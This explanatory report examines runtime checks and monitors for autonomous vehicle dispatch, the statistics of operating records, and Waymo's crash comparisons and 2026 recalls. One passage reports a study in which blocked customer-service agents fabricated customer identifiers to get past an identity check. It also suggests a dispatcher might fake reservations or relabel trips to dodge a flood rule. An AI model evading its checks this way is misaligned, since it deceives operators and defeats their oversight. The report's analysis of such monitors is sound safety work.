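In the experiment closest to dispatch, Tsai and Hariri gave a simulated vehicle faulty commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. Their monitor checks driving safety and the mission's limits several steps ahead. If it rejects a command, the vehicle keeps its lane and slows down instead.

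The table compares this monitor with simpler ones over 108 runs each. The percentages have margins of error of up to nine points.

| Runtime check | Missions completed | Faults detected | Runs that entered a restricted zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Driving safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission limits, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission limits, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

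The monitor that looked only at the current state detected 41% of the faults, but agents using it completed no more missions than agents with no check, because it usually intervened too late. It also triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, compared with five for the predictive monitor. Limit (b), which requires every car to be able to reach an open depot, would present the same problem. A check that waited until a car was out of range of every depot would reliably detect the violation, but too late to correct it.

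Tsai and Hariri also varied how many steps ahead the monitor looked. The vehicle completed 52% to 54% of its missions when the monitor looked one or two steps ahead, and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. Looking further ahead than that made almost no difference. The right number of steps for a fleet would depend on how long its trips last and how far apart its depots are.

On test missions without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the number of steps. These figures are uncertain because the averages in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting. With four steps, the rate was 8%. If the same rate applied to the 200-car fleet, which makes about 400 assignments an hour, the check would reject about 32 good assignments an hour.

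In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a policy trained by reinforcement learning issued the commands. The monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on a particular planner.

Even with the best monitor, the vehicle failed 30 of its 108 missions. In all 30, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission, and in 24 the vehicle failed on driving safety. Detection was late or absent in only nine. Slowing down in lane does not bring a vehicle back to a checkpoint it has missed or out of a zone it has entered. A dispatcher has better options, such as another route, depot or car, but its fallback has to include them.

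### After a rejection

*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives more detail on what a check achieves by itself and what depends on the fallback. The system, from researchers at four American universities, adds software around an existing driving system, so it concerns driving, not dispatch. A program scores each path the driving system proposes on criteria such as collision risk and progress, and rejects those that score too low. Other software corrects errors in what the car has detected around it. If the program rejects every path, a model that processes images and text chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round an obstacle. The program must also approve this manoeuvre.

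The researchers added these parts one at a time, on simulated routes that included many unusual situations:

| Set-up | Success rate | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With the check | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| With the check and corrected detection | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| With the check, corrected detection and recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 14.5 |

The check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car that rejects an unsafe path and has no alternative mostly brakes. Correcting the detection errors improved both figures, since the check then missed fewer pedestrians and raised fewer false alarms. Recovery manoeuvres increased the success rate again but nearly tripled the collisions, because driving past an obstacle is riskier than stopping behind it. Which of the last two set-ups is better depends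 on how many extra collisions an operator would accept to complete more routes, and most would presumably accept very few.

Having more manoeuvres available did not by itself raise the success rate. When software picked one at random, the rate was 73%, slightly below the 74% for the cautious fallback. A dispatcher that tried another depot at random after a rejected trip might do no better.

The researchers also compared *AutoAgent0* with other runtime methods on 160 routes. A method that brakes whenever the car is too close to something lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, and one that slows down when the driving system's output seems uncertain lowered it to 46.3%. *AutoAgent0* raised it to 83.8%. The size of its advantage is uncertain because its developers set up the competing methods themselves and ran each route only once. The drop in success under cautious braking is easier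 to believe because it fits the results for the check alone.

Recovery also has drawbacks that the success rate does not measure. On these difficult routes, the car had to start a recovery about 20 times per kilometre, and choosing a manoeuvre took seconds. That is a long time for a car in traffic, though a dispatcher could often wait that long.

A language-model agent can respond to a rejection by trying to get around the check. Dantas and Nowroozi describe a 2026 study by Sah and colleagues in which a check blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the check blocked them, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check. It blocked those attempts too, and the agents kept trying until the task failed.

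The study used two small open models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures. Stronger models may react better. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a block. But trying to do so would be dangerous in a dispatcher, which might invent a depot reservation or relabel an ordinary trip as a recall to avoid a flood rule. The check should therefore read reservations, battery levels and closures from the fleet's own records, never from the dispatcher's messages.

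Blocking doesn't always reduce the number of finished tasks. Agent-C, the contract system for tool calls, has the model replace a call that breaks the contract with a compliant one. According to Dantas and Nowroozi, Agent-C raised GPT-5's task score from 66.1% to 70.6% and brought compliance to 100%.

Another option is to warn before a violation becomes likely. ProbGuard learns from past runs how often a situation leads to trouble. Dantas and Nowroozi report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65%, while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. In driving tests, it warned up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) contains no experiment but proposes a research direction in which language models make such predictions and a conventional monitor ignores any it cannot verify. For a dispatcher, a model might use a weather report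 to predict which depot road will flood next.

### Commands that the agent has failed to send

All these checks respond to something the agent proposes, but some of the fleet's limits require the dispatcher to act, for example by recalling every car from an area when a flood alert begins. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) addresses this problem for an in-car assistant that controls windows, climate, navigation and charging.

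A language model first translates the manufacturer's written policy into rules, and ordinary code then applies as many of them as it can. One policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. If the assistant proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the code returns the two missing commands, ready to run, to close the driver's and front passenger's windows.

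The code bases this on the state the car would be in after the proposed commands, so if the assistant also proposed opening all the windows to 50%, the code would require it to close them all.

The 200-car fleet could use the same method for recalls. If 14 cars were in the alert area and the dispatcher recalled only 11, the code would list the three missing recalls. But the in-car system applies its rules only when the assistant drafts a response, so the fleet would still need a separate program to run the code whenever an alert arrives.

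Bouchekir and colleagues entered their system in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. It succeeded in all three attempts on 53.3% of the tasks, one task more than the organisers' own agent (50.0%). It succeeded at least once on 80.0%, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' agent. They used Claude Opus 4.8 but do not name the model behind the organisers' agent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks. Isolating that effect would require testing the same agent with and without them.

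The drawbacks are clearer. Each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the organisers' agent, and each attempt used more than four times as much text. With a new assignment every nine seconds, a dispatcher that needed 19 seconds for each would keep falling further behind unless it handled several at once.

The system did best on tasks that tested whether the assistant would make things up, succeeding in 90% of attempts. Code can easily check whether an identifier appeared in an earlier result. It did worst on ambiguous requests, at 50%. Code can confirm that the assistant asked the driver a question, but not whether it should have. A dispatcher's check would have similar trouble with a police message that leaves it unclear whether a road is closed.

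If one of the system's 25 fixed checks crashes, the system ignores it so that a faulty check cannot block a good response. This makes sense when the worst outcome is an open window, but it would be unsafe in a fleet. If the flood check crashes, the fleet's software should hold the trip.

### One layer of checking or several

The experiments are also relevant to the claim by Bensalem and colleagues that no single layer of checking can make an agent safe. Bensalem and colleagues calculate how reliable the combination would be if separate layers checked the plan, the present conditions and the movement.

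If each of the three layers works in 99.9% of cases, all three work in at least 99.7%, even if their failures never coincide. In a service with 500,000 trips a week, at least one layer could therefore fail on up to 1,500 of them. The combination can't be more reliable than its weakest layer, so if the layer that checks for closures and floods works in only 95% of cases, all three work in at most 95%, however reliable the other two are.

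These calculations need reliable figures for each layer, which are hard to get. Each step an agent takes depends on its earlier steps, so standard statistical methods for independent samples do not apply. A new version of the model requires new measurements. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness in it can affect them all. Bensalem and colleagues list these as open problems, and their paper reports no experiment of its own.

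Tsai and Hariri's results support part of the claim, since the monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the faulty missions. But their best monitor checked both driving safety and mission limits in one program. This suggests that the number of layers matters less than whether the checks together get all the information they need when they need it.

The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion. It surveys eleven fields of research and finds none that provides a complete check between an AI model and a physical action. It focuses on "silent failures", in which a system keeps running normally while acting on a false picture of the world. The review is selective, and its author runs a company, STATE16.

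In one example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. Its view is blocked, so it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but an outdated map shows more. A content filter passes the instruction because fetching a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller allows the speed because it relies on the map. Nothing checks whether the map is still reliable. An old flood-alert feed could mislead a dispatcher in the same way.

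Or also points out that success rates do not measure whether a check made the right decision. This applies to most of the experiments here. Experimenters can compare each car's route with the true state of the roads more easily than a real operator can, because the simulator contains that state.

The systematic review by Dantas and Nowroozi is the broadest assessment of the evidence. Among 38 studies of language-model agents, it found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole plan. Runtime monitoring was the most mature approach, but its guarantees covered only single actions or a few steps. By contrast, the proofs about shields hold indefinitely because they assume a complete model of what can happen next. A dispatcher's roads, batteries and depots are easier to model than most of what a general-purpose agent deals with, so a guarantee for a whole trip may be more achievable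 in dispatch than in the settings the review covers.

Dantas and Nowroozi also graded the evidence for nine main claims. Seven received the lowest grade, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. One of the seven, based on AgentSpec and Agent-C, is the claim that runtime checks achieve 100% compliance in closed settings. One person did the review's original screening, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that the screening had missed.

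### From one simulated car to a fleet

None of the four main experiments tested the dispatch of a whole fleet. The driving tests by Wang and colleagues, the missions of Tsai and Hariri and the routes in *AutoAgent0* each involved decisions for one vehicle, and Bouchekir and colleagues tested an assistant inside one car. DiDi's live trials covered dispatch across whole cities, but they measured commercial results with human drivers, who could refuse a bad instruction. A test with one car cannot show what happens when ten cars compete for six depot bays, or when 40 rejected trips all switch to the same alternative road.

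A fleet experiment would depend heavily on its simulator. An operator can validate the simulator by replaying a real day's requests, closures and commands, then comparing the simulated arrival times, energy use and congestion with the records. The comparison should use days not used to tune the simulator and concentrate on conditions in which vehicles come close to breaching the limits. If the simulator underestimates energy use on cold nights by 20%, cars that would run flat in reality will reach their depots in the simulation, and the experiment will count no violations of limit (b).

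Once a new check changes the commands in a replay of an old day, the simulated cars take routes that they did not take on that day, so there are no records of those routes to compare with the simulation. The operator would need a small live trial, perhaps with a few cars and staff watching, to find out whether the simulator is still accurate.

Testing in more than one simulator makes the evidence slightly stronger. *AutoAgent0* improved results in two simulators, one with photorealistic images, so its benefit probably doesn't come from a quirk of either. Both simulators could still misrepresent real traffic in the same way.

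Rare events are also hard to study with random simulations. If flood alerts occur on one evening in 200, a simulation of 2,000 random evenings will include only about ten with an alert. Researchers therefore choose difficult cases deliberately. Tsai and Hariri activated their faults near checkpoints, zone boundaries and points where fuel was tight, and Fail2Drive, one of the benchmarks for *AutoAgent0*, pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them. Choosing difficult cases is an efficient way to compare two set-ups, but the resulting failure rates do not apply to ordinary trips.

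An operator can correct for this if it knows how common each situation is. Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 flood evenings, and the fleet breaks limit (c) on 20 of them, or 2%. Since one evening in 200 has an alert, the expected rate is one violation in 10,000 evenings. If alerts became four times as common, the rate would rise to one in 2,500 with the same dispatcher and check.

The correction works only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. Varying the weather, traffic and closures at random can produce some combinations that nobody planned, such as a depot closing during a flood while a stadium empties, but it can't add types of event that the simulator doesn't contain. If the programmers left out burst water mains, the fleet won't encounter one in simulation, however many evenings are run.

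## Operating records: what trips and miles can show

Unlike a simulated fleet, a fleet in service encounters whatever happens in its city. But dangerous events are rare, so even a long operating record without one may be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean year shows

Suppose a service completes n trips and none of them breaks a safety limit. Let p be the probability that a trip breaks one. If the trips are independent and p is the same for all of them, the probability of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a record becomes, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%:

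(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

A service with 500,000 trips a week makes 26 million a year. If none of them has a violation, the bound is 3 divided by 26 million, or about 1.2 in 10 million. That is low for a single trip, but it still allows an average of three violations a year. To show that violations happen no more than once a year, the operator would need three years without one.

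A single violation raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the bound to 1.8 in 10 million. The service would then need roughly 30 more weeks without a second violation to bring the bound back to 1.2 in 10 million.

The formula also assumes that every trip tests the limit. Limit (c) of the invented fleet, which forbids starting a trip into an area under a flood alert, is irrelevant on a dry day. If only one trip request in 1,000 involves such an area, the year has 26,000 tests of limit (c), and the bound is about 1.2 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times weaker than if every trip tested it.

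A trip counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a violation. If the operator's records show only half of all violations, the true bound on the violation rate is twice the one calculated from those records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains what good records require, using the example of a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres. Later data usually show whether allowing a manoeuvre was a mistake, but when the monitor blocks one, the danger may never appear, and an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened. A dispatcher's runtime check raises the same problem. Corrected closure records can show whether a blocked route was really closed, but only a simulation can show whether the car would have run out of charge.

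Many logs record that a monitor failed without recording whether it missed a danger or blocked something harmless. Salako and Muhammad found that treating all failures alike can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the statistics are cautious. In an example with two failures, confidence in the monitor grew with each clean run when the analysis ignored the type of failure, but stayed at zero when it allowed for both types under the weakest assumptions. They advise assessors who don't know the types to work through every possible mix and use the least favourable result.

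### Updates, new cities and shared errors

The bound applies to one dispatcher in one set of conditions, and operators keep changing both. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the same version of the software drove them. If the operator releases new software every two weeks, each version dispatches a million trips, and a clean record bounds its rate at 3 in a million, which is 26 times the bound for the whole year. If a tenth of those trips are in a new city with its own closure feed, the bound for that city is 3 in 100,000.

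Discarding all the old evidence after every change would be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that stays in one city as the seasons change. An assessor with good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones can carry over some of the earlier evidence. For a dispatcher, this belief might be reasonable after a change to the pricing rules, but a clean record from the dry season would be a poor basis for predicting how the dispatcher will behave during floods.

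The calculation is further off when many cars share an error. Suppose the dispatcher loads a new map every day, and a faulty map would send 500 cars down closed roads before anyone noticed. The year's 26 million trips then depend on only 365 maps. If the year passes without an error, the upper bound on the rate of faulty maps is 3 in 365, or about 0.8%. That allows up to three faulty maps and 1,500 wrong trips a year, whereas the simple formula allowed only three wrong trips for the same record.

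Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study cases where an assessor only suspects that test results are linked, for example because one failure makes the next more likely. They use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the software meets its target, and the method finds the lowest final confidence consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

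If the assessor starts with too little confidence, a growing run of successes eventually lowers confidence in the software. In some cases, a record with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few. Salako and Muhammad found a similar decline and explain that steady, easy conditions can produce long clean runs even in unreliable software. A year without a flood gives a dispatcher such conditions. These are worst-case results, so they don't mean that clean trips usually count against a fleet. However, an operator can't make up for doubts about independence just by collecting more of the same trips.

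Evidence from before deployment can make a failure-free record much more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if all we know about a system is that it ran for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n is only about 50%. If we were already 95% confident that it contained no faults, we could expect about 10n more hours without failure. An operator can therefore expand in stages, starting with a small fleet and a short period, for which modest testing is enough, and using the record from each period to justify the next.

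The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, and points out that the earliest users bear the most risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the approach needs justified confidence at the start. For a dispatcher, a proved runtime check could provide some of that confidence, but only for failures that the proof's model covers.

### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

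The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driving, not dispatch. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

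Real cars will be involved in some deaths, and estimating the death rate to within 20% would take much longer. The estimate would require about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before release, developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough. At the time, Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

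Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's first figure of 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question of deaths. RAND's miles had to be free of deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would still take about 32 times as many miles.

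Kalra and Paddock put the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet with no injuries could show that it was below that rate in about 4 million miles. Waymo's fleet has had injury crashes and so needs more miles, but it has now driven enough to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers in several cities.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's comparison counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. Waymo's cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That amounts to 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance the cars drove. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common.

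The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the federal government. The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% less common, and Waymo made no such correction for them, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

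The figures combine all of Waymo's software releases. Waymo argues that researchers often group versions this way and that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair, but a good average over many releases can hide a bad release. Waymo uses a separate approval process, not these figures, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison. Companies had to file federal crash reports even for trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions in these reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the incidents involving automated vehicles met that standard.

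Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, but the two analyses are not fully independent because IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo supplied. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues also warn that researchers cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow.

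The results depend considerably on the human baseline. Waymo's injury-crash rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The gap between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles reflects differences in the human rates more than in the robotaxis' performance. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco. That figure does not contradict Waymo's, because it includes crashes without injuries and covers an earlier period, but the difference is a good reason not to quote a single percentage as if it applied everywhere.

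A more basic criticism is that the average driver is a low standard. Electrek stressed the word "average" in its headline on the IIHS result, and the institute's president acknowledged that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace taxis might reasonably want a comparison with sober professional drivers.

Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on roads as they are now, and that there are no public mileage figures for sober drivers or for taxis. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models. The drivers of those recent models could still have been drunk or distracted.

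Comparing Waymo with careful drivers instead of average ones would probably narrow the gap in injury crash rates but not close it. If careful drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs. Critics can more reasonably dispute the size of the reduction than the conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on the streets where they operate.

The comparison with human drivers is also weaker for dispatch because a dispatcher helps determine which miles a fleet drives. If it keeps cars in their depots during storms, the fleet avoids some of the most dangerous hours, while human crashes in those hours remain in the baseline. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but it can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its figures cover the whole service, including the driving system, the dispatcher and remote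 assistance, so they can't be used to work out how much any one of these contributed.

### Limits broken without a crash

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates would reveal little about whether a dispatcher keeps to its limits, because most violations don't end in a crash. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a California freeway without a collision or injury. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it would have excluded this incident even if one of the cars had crashed.

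Suppose the service with 26 million trips a year sends a car into a closed area once in every 10,000 trips, and one in 1,000 of those cars has an injury crash as a result. That makes 2,600 violations and about three injury crashes a year. If the average trip is five miles long and the fleet has Waymo's overall crash rate, it will have about 87 injury crashes a year from all causes, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about nine. If the dispatcher sent cars into closed areas twice as often the following year, the three extra crashes would be too few to distinguish from chance variation.

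Crash totals also omit harm of other kinds, such as the delay to an ambulance behind a stopped car.

*In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British research company TRL, argues that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough for a regulator. It calls for both lagging indicators, which count harm after it has happened, and leading indicators, which give warning beforehand.

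### Counting broken assumptions

A safety performance indicator measures whether a claim in a safety case still holds. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for these indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a specific claim. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the operator has to revise the safety case. A dispatcher's average pickup time is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

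Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep at least a metre away from pedestrians. Passing closer than that usually hurts nobody, but it shows that something isn't working as intended. If one car does it often, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault.

An indicator tracks a fleet over time, whereas a runtime check acts on one command at a time. Koopman and Kane point out that some problems become visible only across a fleet's history. For example, if a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the allowed one or the start of a trend.

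The 200-car fleet could start with three indicators, one for each of its original limits. The thresholds below are invented. The last column uses the 3/n formula to calculate how long a clean record must be to support each claim with 95% confidence. These lengths are based on the assumptions that the fleet makes 400 trips an hour around the clock, closures affect one trip in 100, and the city has 40 flood alerts a year.

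| What the operator counts | Denominator | Threshold | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Trips on which a car entered a closed road segment | Trips whose shortest route crossed a closed segment | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trips, or about 10 months |
| (b) Trips that used over 15% more energy than forecast | All completed trips | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 trips, or about a month |
| (c) Flood alerts that reached the dispatcher over 3 minutes late, or never | All flood alerts issued | 1 in 100 | 300 alerts, or 7.5 years |

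The first indicator counts violations of limit (a) directly. Its denominator includes only trips that a closure affected, because trips on open roads would lower the violation rate without testing the limit. The count has to use corrected closure records, because the dispatcher's own list would miss every violation caused by a closure that was listed late or not at all.

The second indicator tests the assumption behind limit (b), that a 15% margin covers any error in the energy forecast. A trip can break this assumption and still end with plenty of charge, so the operator can detect the problem long before a car is stranded. Every trip tests the forecast, so a month of trips is enough in principle, but trips in mild weather reveal little about how accurate the forecast will be in January. One cold night can affect all 200 cars at once, so the operator should report cold nights separately.

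The third checks whether the dispatcher receives the information it needs to obey limit (c). The operator has to take the denominator from the weather service's own list of alerts, because the dispatcher's log will omit any alert that never arrived. Real alerts are too rare to support the claim in a reasonable time. A daily test message would provide 300 results in about 10 months, but tests sent in calm weather don't show whether the feed works in a storm.

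The operator can act on bad results before the full period ends. Suppose cars enter closed segments on three of the first 1,000 trips in the first indicator's denominator. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and the entries were independent, the probability of three or more would be about 1 in 6,500, so the claim is almost certainly false. But if all three cars followed the same missing closure, the entries were not independent, and the operator has evidence of a single failure in the closure feed that put three cars into a hazard.

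## Incident reports: vehicles sent where conditions had changed

An operator can tell from a count of broken limits that something is wrong, but needs a detailed account of what happened to find the cause. For driverless fleets, recall filings are among the most detailed public accounts. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must write a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, which publishes it. Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall usually means sending new software to the fleet or changing where and when the cars may run.

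In 2026, Waymo repeatedly restricted where its cars could go to contain faults in how they drove. For example, if a car might drive into deep water, the company can try to keep it off roads that are likely to flood. Like the safety limits of the invented 200-car fleet, such a restriction depends on current information, and some program has to apply it to each trip. Waymo does not say in the filings whether the dispatcher, the route planner or the driving system does this, so the filings are good evidence about limits on where cars go but only indirect evidence about dispatch software.

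### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, reported that the water then swept the car into a creek. Since the sensors had detected the danger, the fault was in the decision to continue.

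Waymo restricted the whole fleet of 3,791 cars the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to bar them from driving at times and in places where they were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today, the company described this as limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain. Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, while it was still working on a permanent remedy. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to describe that remedy in an amended report.

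The restriction took hours to put in place, whereas reliably changing how a car responds to water can take months. But it removed the need for the car to stop at the water's edge only if Waymo knew in advance which roads might flood and when.

A month later, on 20 May, a storm hit Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told Claims Journal that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Waymo uses these alerts in its flood planning but told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that they are "just one of the inputs". If so, either the other inputs also failed to trigger the restriction in time, or the restriction was in force but didn't cover that road.

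The second explanation is plausible for at least part of what happened that day. AJC's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a different Waymo car, which got stuck three times. It first pulled over into a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later, it drove onto a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for several minutes and got out by itself. It then got stuck under a bridge after choosing the right-hand lane, although traffic was moving more easily through the shallower water on the left. Waymo's filing concerned higher-speed roads, and a church car park is not one. AJC does not give the speed limits of the other two roads.

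Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse the car manually on two of these occasions, though the agent may have proposed a path instead of steering. Either way, the agent helped only after the car was in the water.

The cars in San Antonio and Atlanta that prompted Waymo to act were both empty, so they were presumably on their way to a pickup, a waiting place or a depot. An empty car moving to a better waiting place can stay where it is with almost no downside. Deciding whether to hold back a car on its way to a stranded passenger is harder. In its San Antonio filing, Waymo does not explain why the car was making the trip, which is the most important fact for judging the dispatch decision.

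In Atlanta, Waymo monitors the weather, but the plan was for Uber to dispatch the cars. Neither company has publicly explained how a flood restriction takes effect if Uber is choosing the trips.

AJC also asked how a car would respond to a flood with another cause, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. A limit triggered only by weather data would not take effect if such a flood happened in dry weather.

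Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after the storm and had already suspended it in San Antonio in late April. A suspension is a much cruder limit, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which road will flood. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company did the same there in November, when several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Campbell describes the cars as unable to navigate the streets, which could mean that they drove into deep water, as in April, or that they correctly stopped in front of it and blocked the road.

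### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed parts of freeways at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The first six cases were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned.

Unlike a flash flood, the work behind these closures had a planned time and place, so a record of each closure should have existed before any car arrived. Limit (a) of the 200-car fleet, which bans routes through closed areas, could have prevented such entries if the fleet had received the record.

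Waymo's account doesn't establish whether the planned route led the car into the roadwork. The company may never have received the closures, or it may have had the wrong times for them. Or it may have planned a route around the work that the car failed to follow. A better data feed would supply the missing closures but wouldn't prevent a car from leaving its planned route.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, began meeting about these cases on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said this happened because the driving system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction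 zone, or both.

Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo car that sped through a construction zone that month with police behind it. Slade told CBS News that the car accelerated despite signs and lights ahead and he thought they would die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

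A limit on routes would have been less useful in the Bay Area than in Phoenix. When workers close one lane, the freeway remains open, so a check that treats the freeway as a single segment will approve the trip. The operator could record closures lane by lane, but it would then need to know every time a crew moved its cones. Or it could ban its cars from any stretch with a closed lane, which requires less detail but causes many more detours.

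On 19 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the causes. In the original version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, it promised software improvements and new operating procedures without describing them. It described them in the amended version, which it sent to NHTSA on 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may already be in one. Waymo also made operational changes to identify planned construction zones, and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that enters one. It started updating cars on 16 June and had finished by 29 June.

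According to the amended filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but public service took longer to resume. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported at the end of July that passengers would get freeway trips again first in Phoenix, then in the Bay Area and Los Angeles. The cars may have driven on freeways without public passengers during the intervening five weeks, which would have been a sensible way to test the remedy, but this is unclear. SFist adds that the updates covered routing as well as the recognition of construction zones, so Waymo apparently did not rely on the driving system alone to fix the problem.

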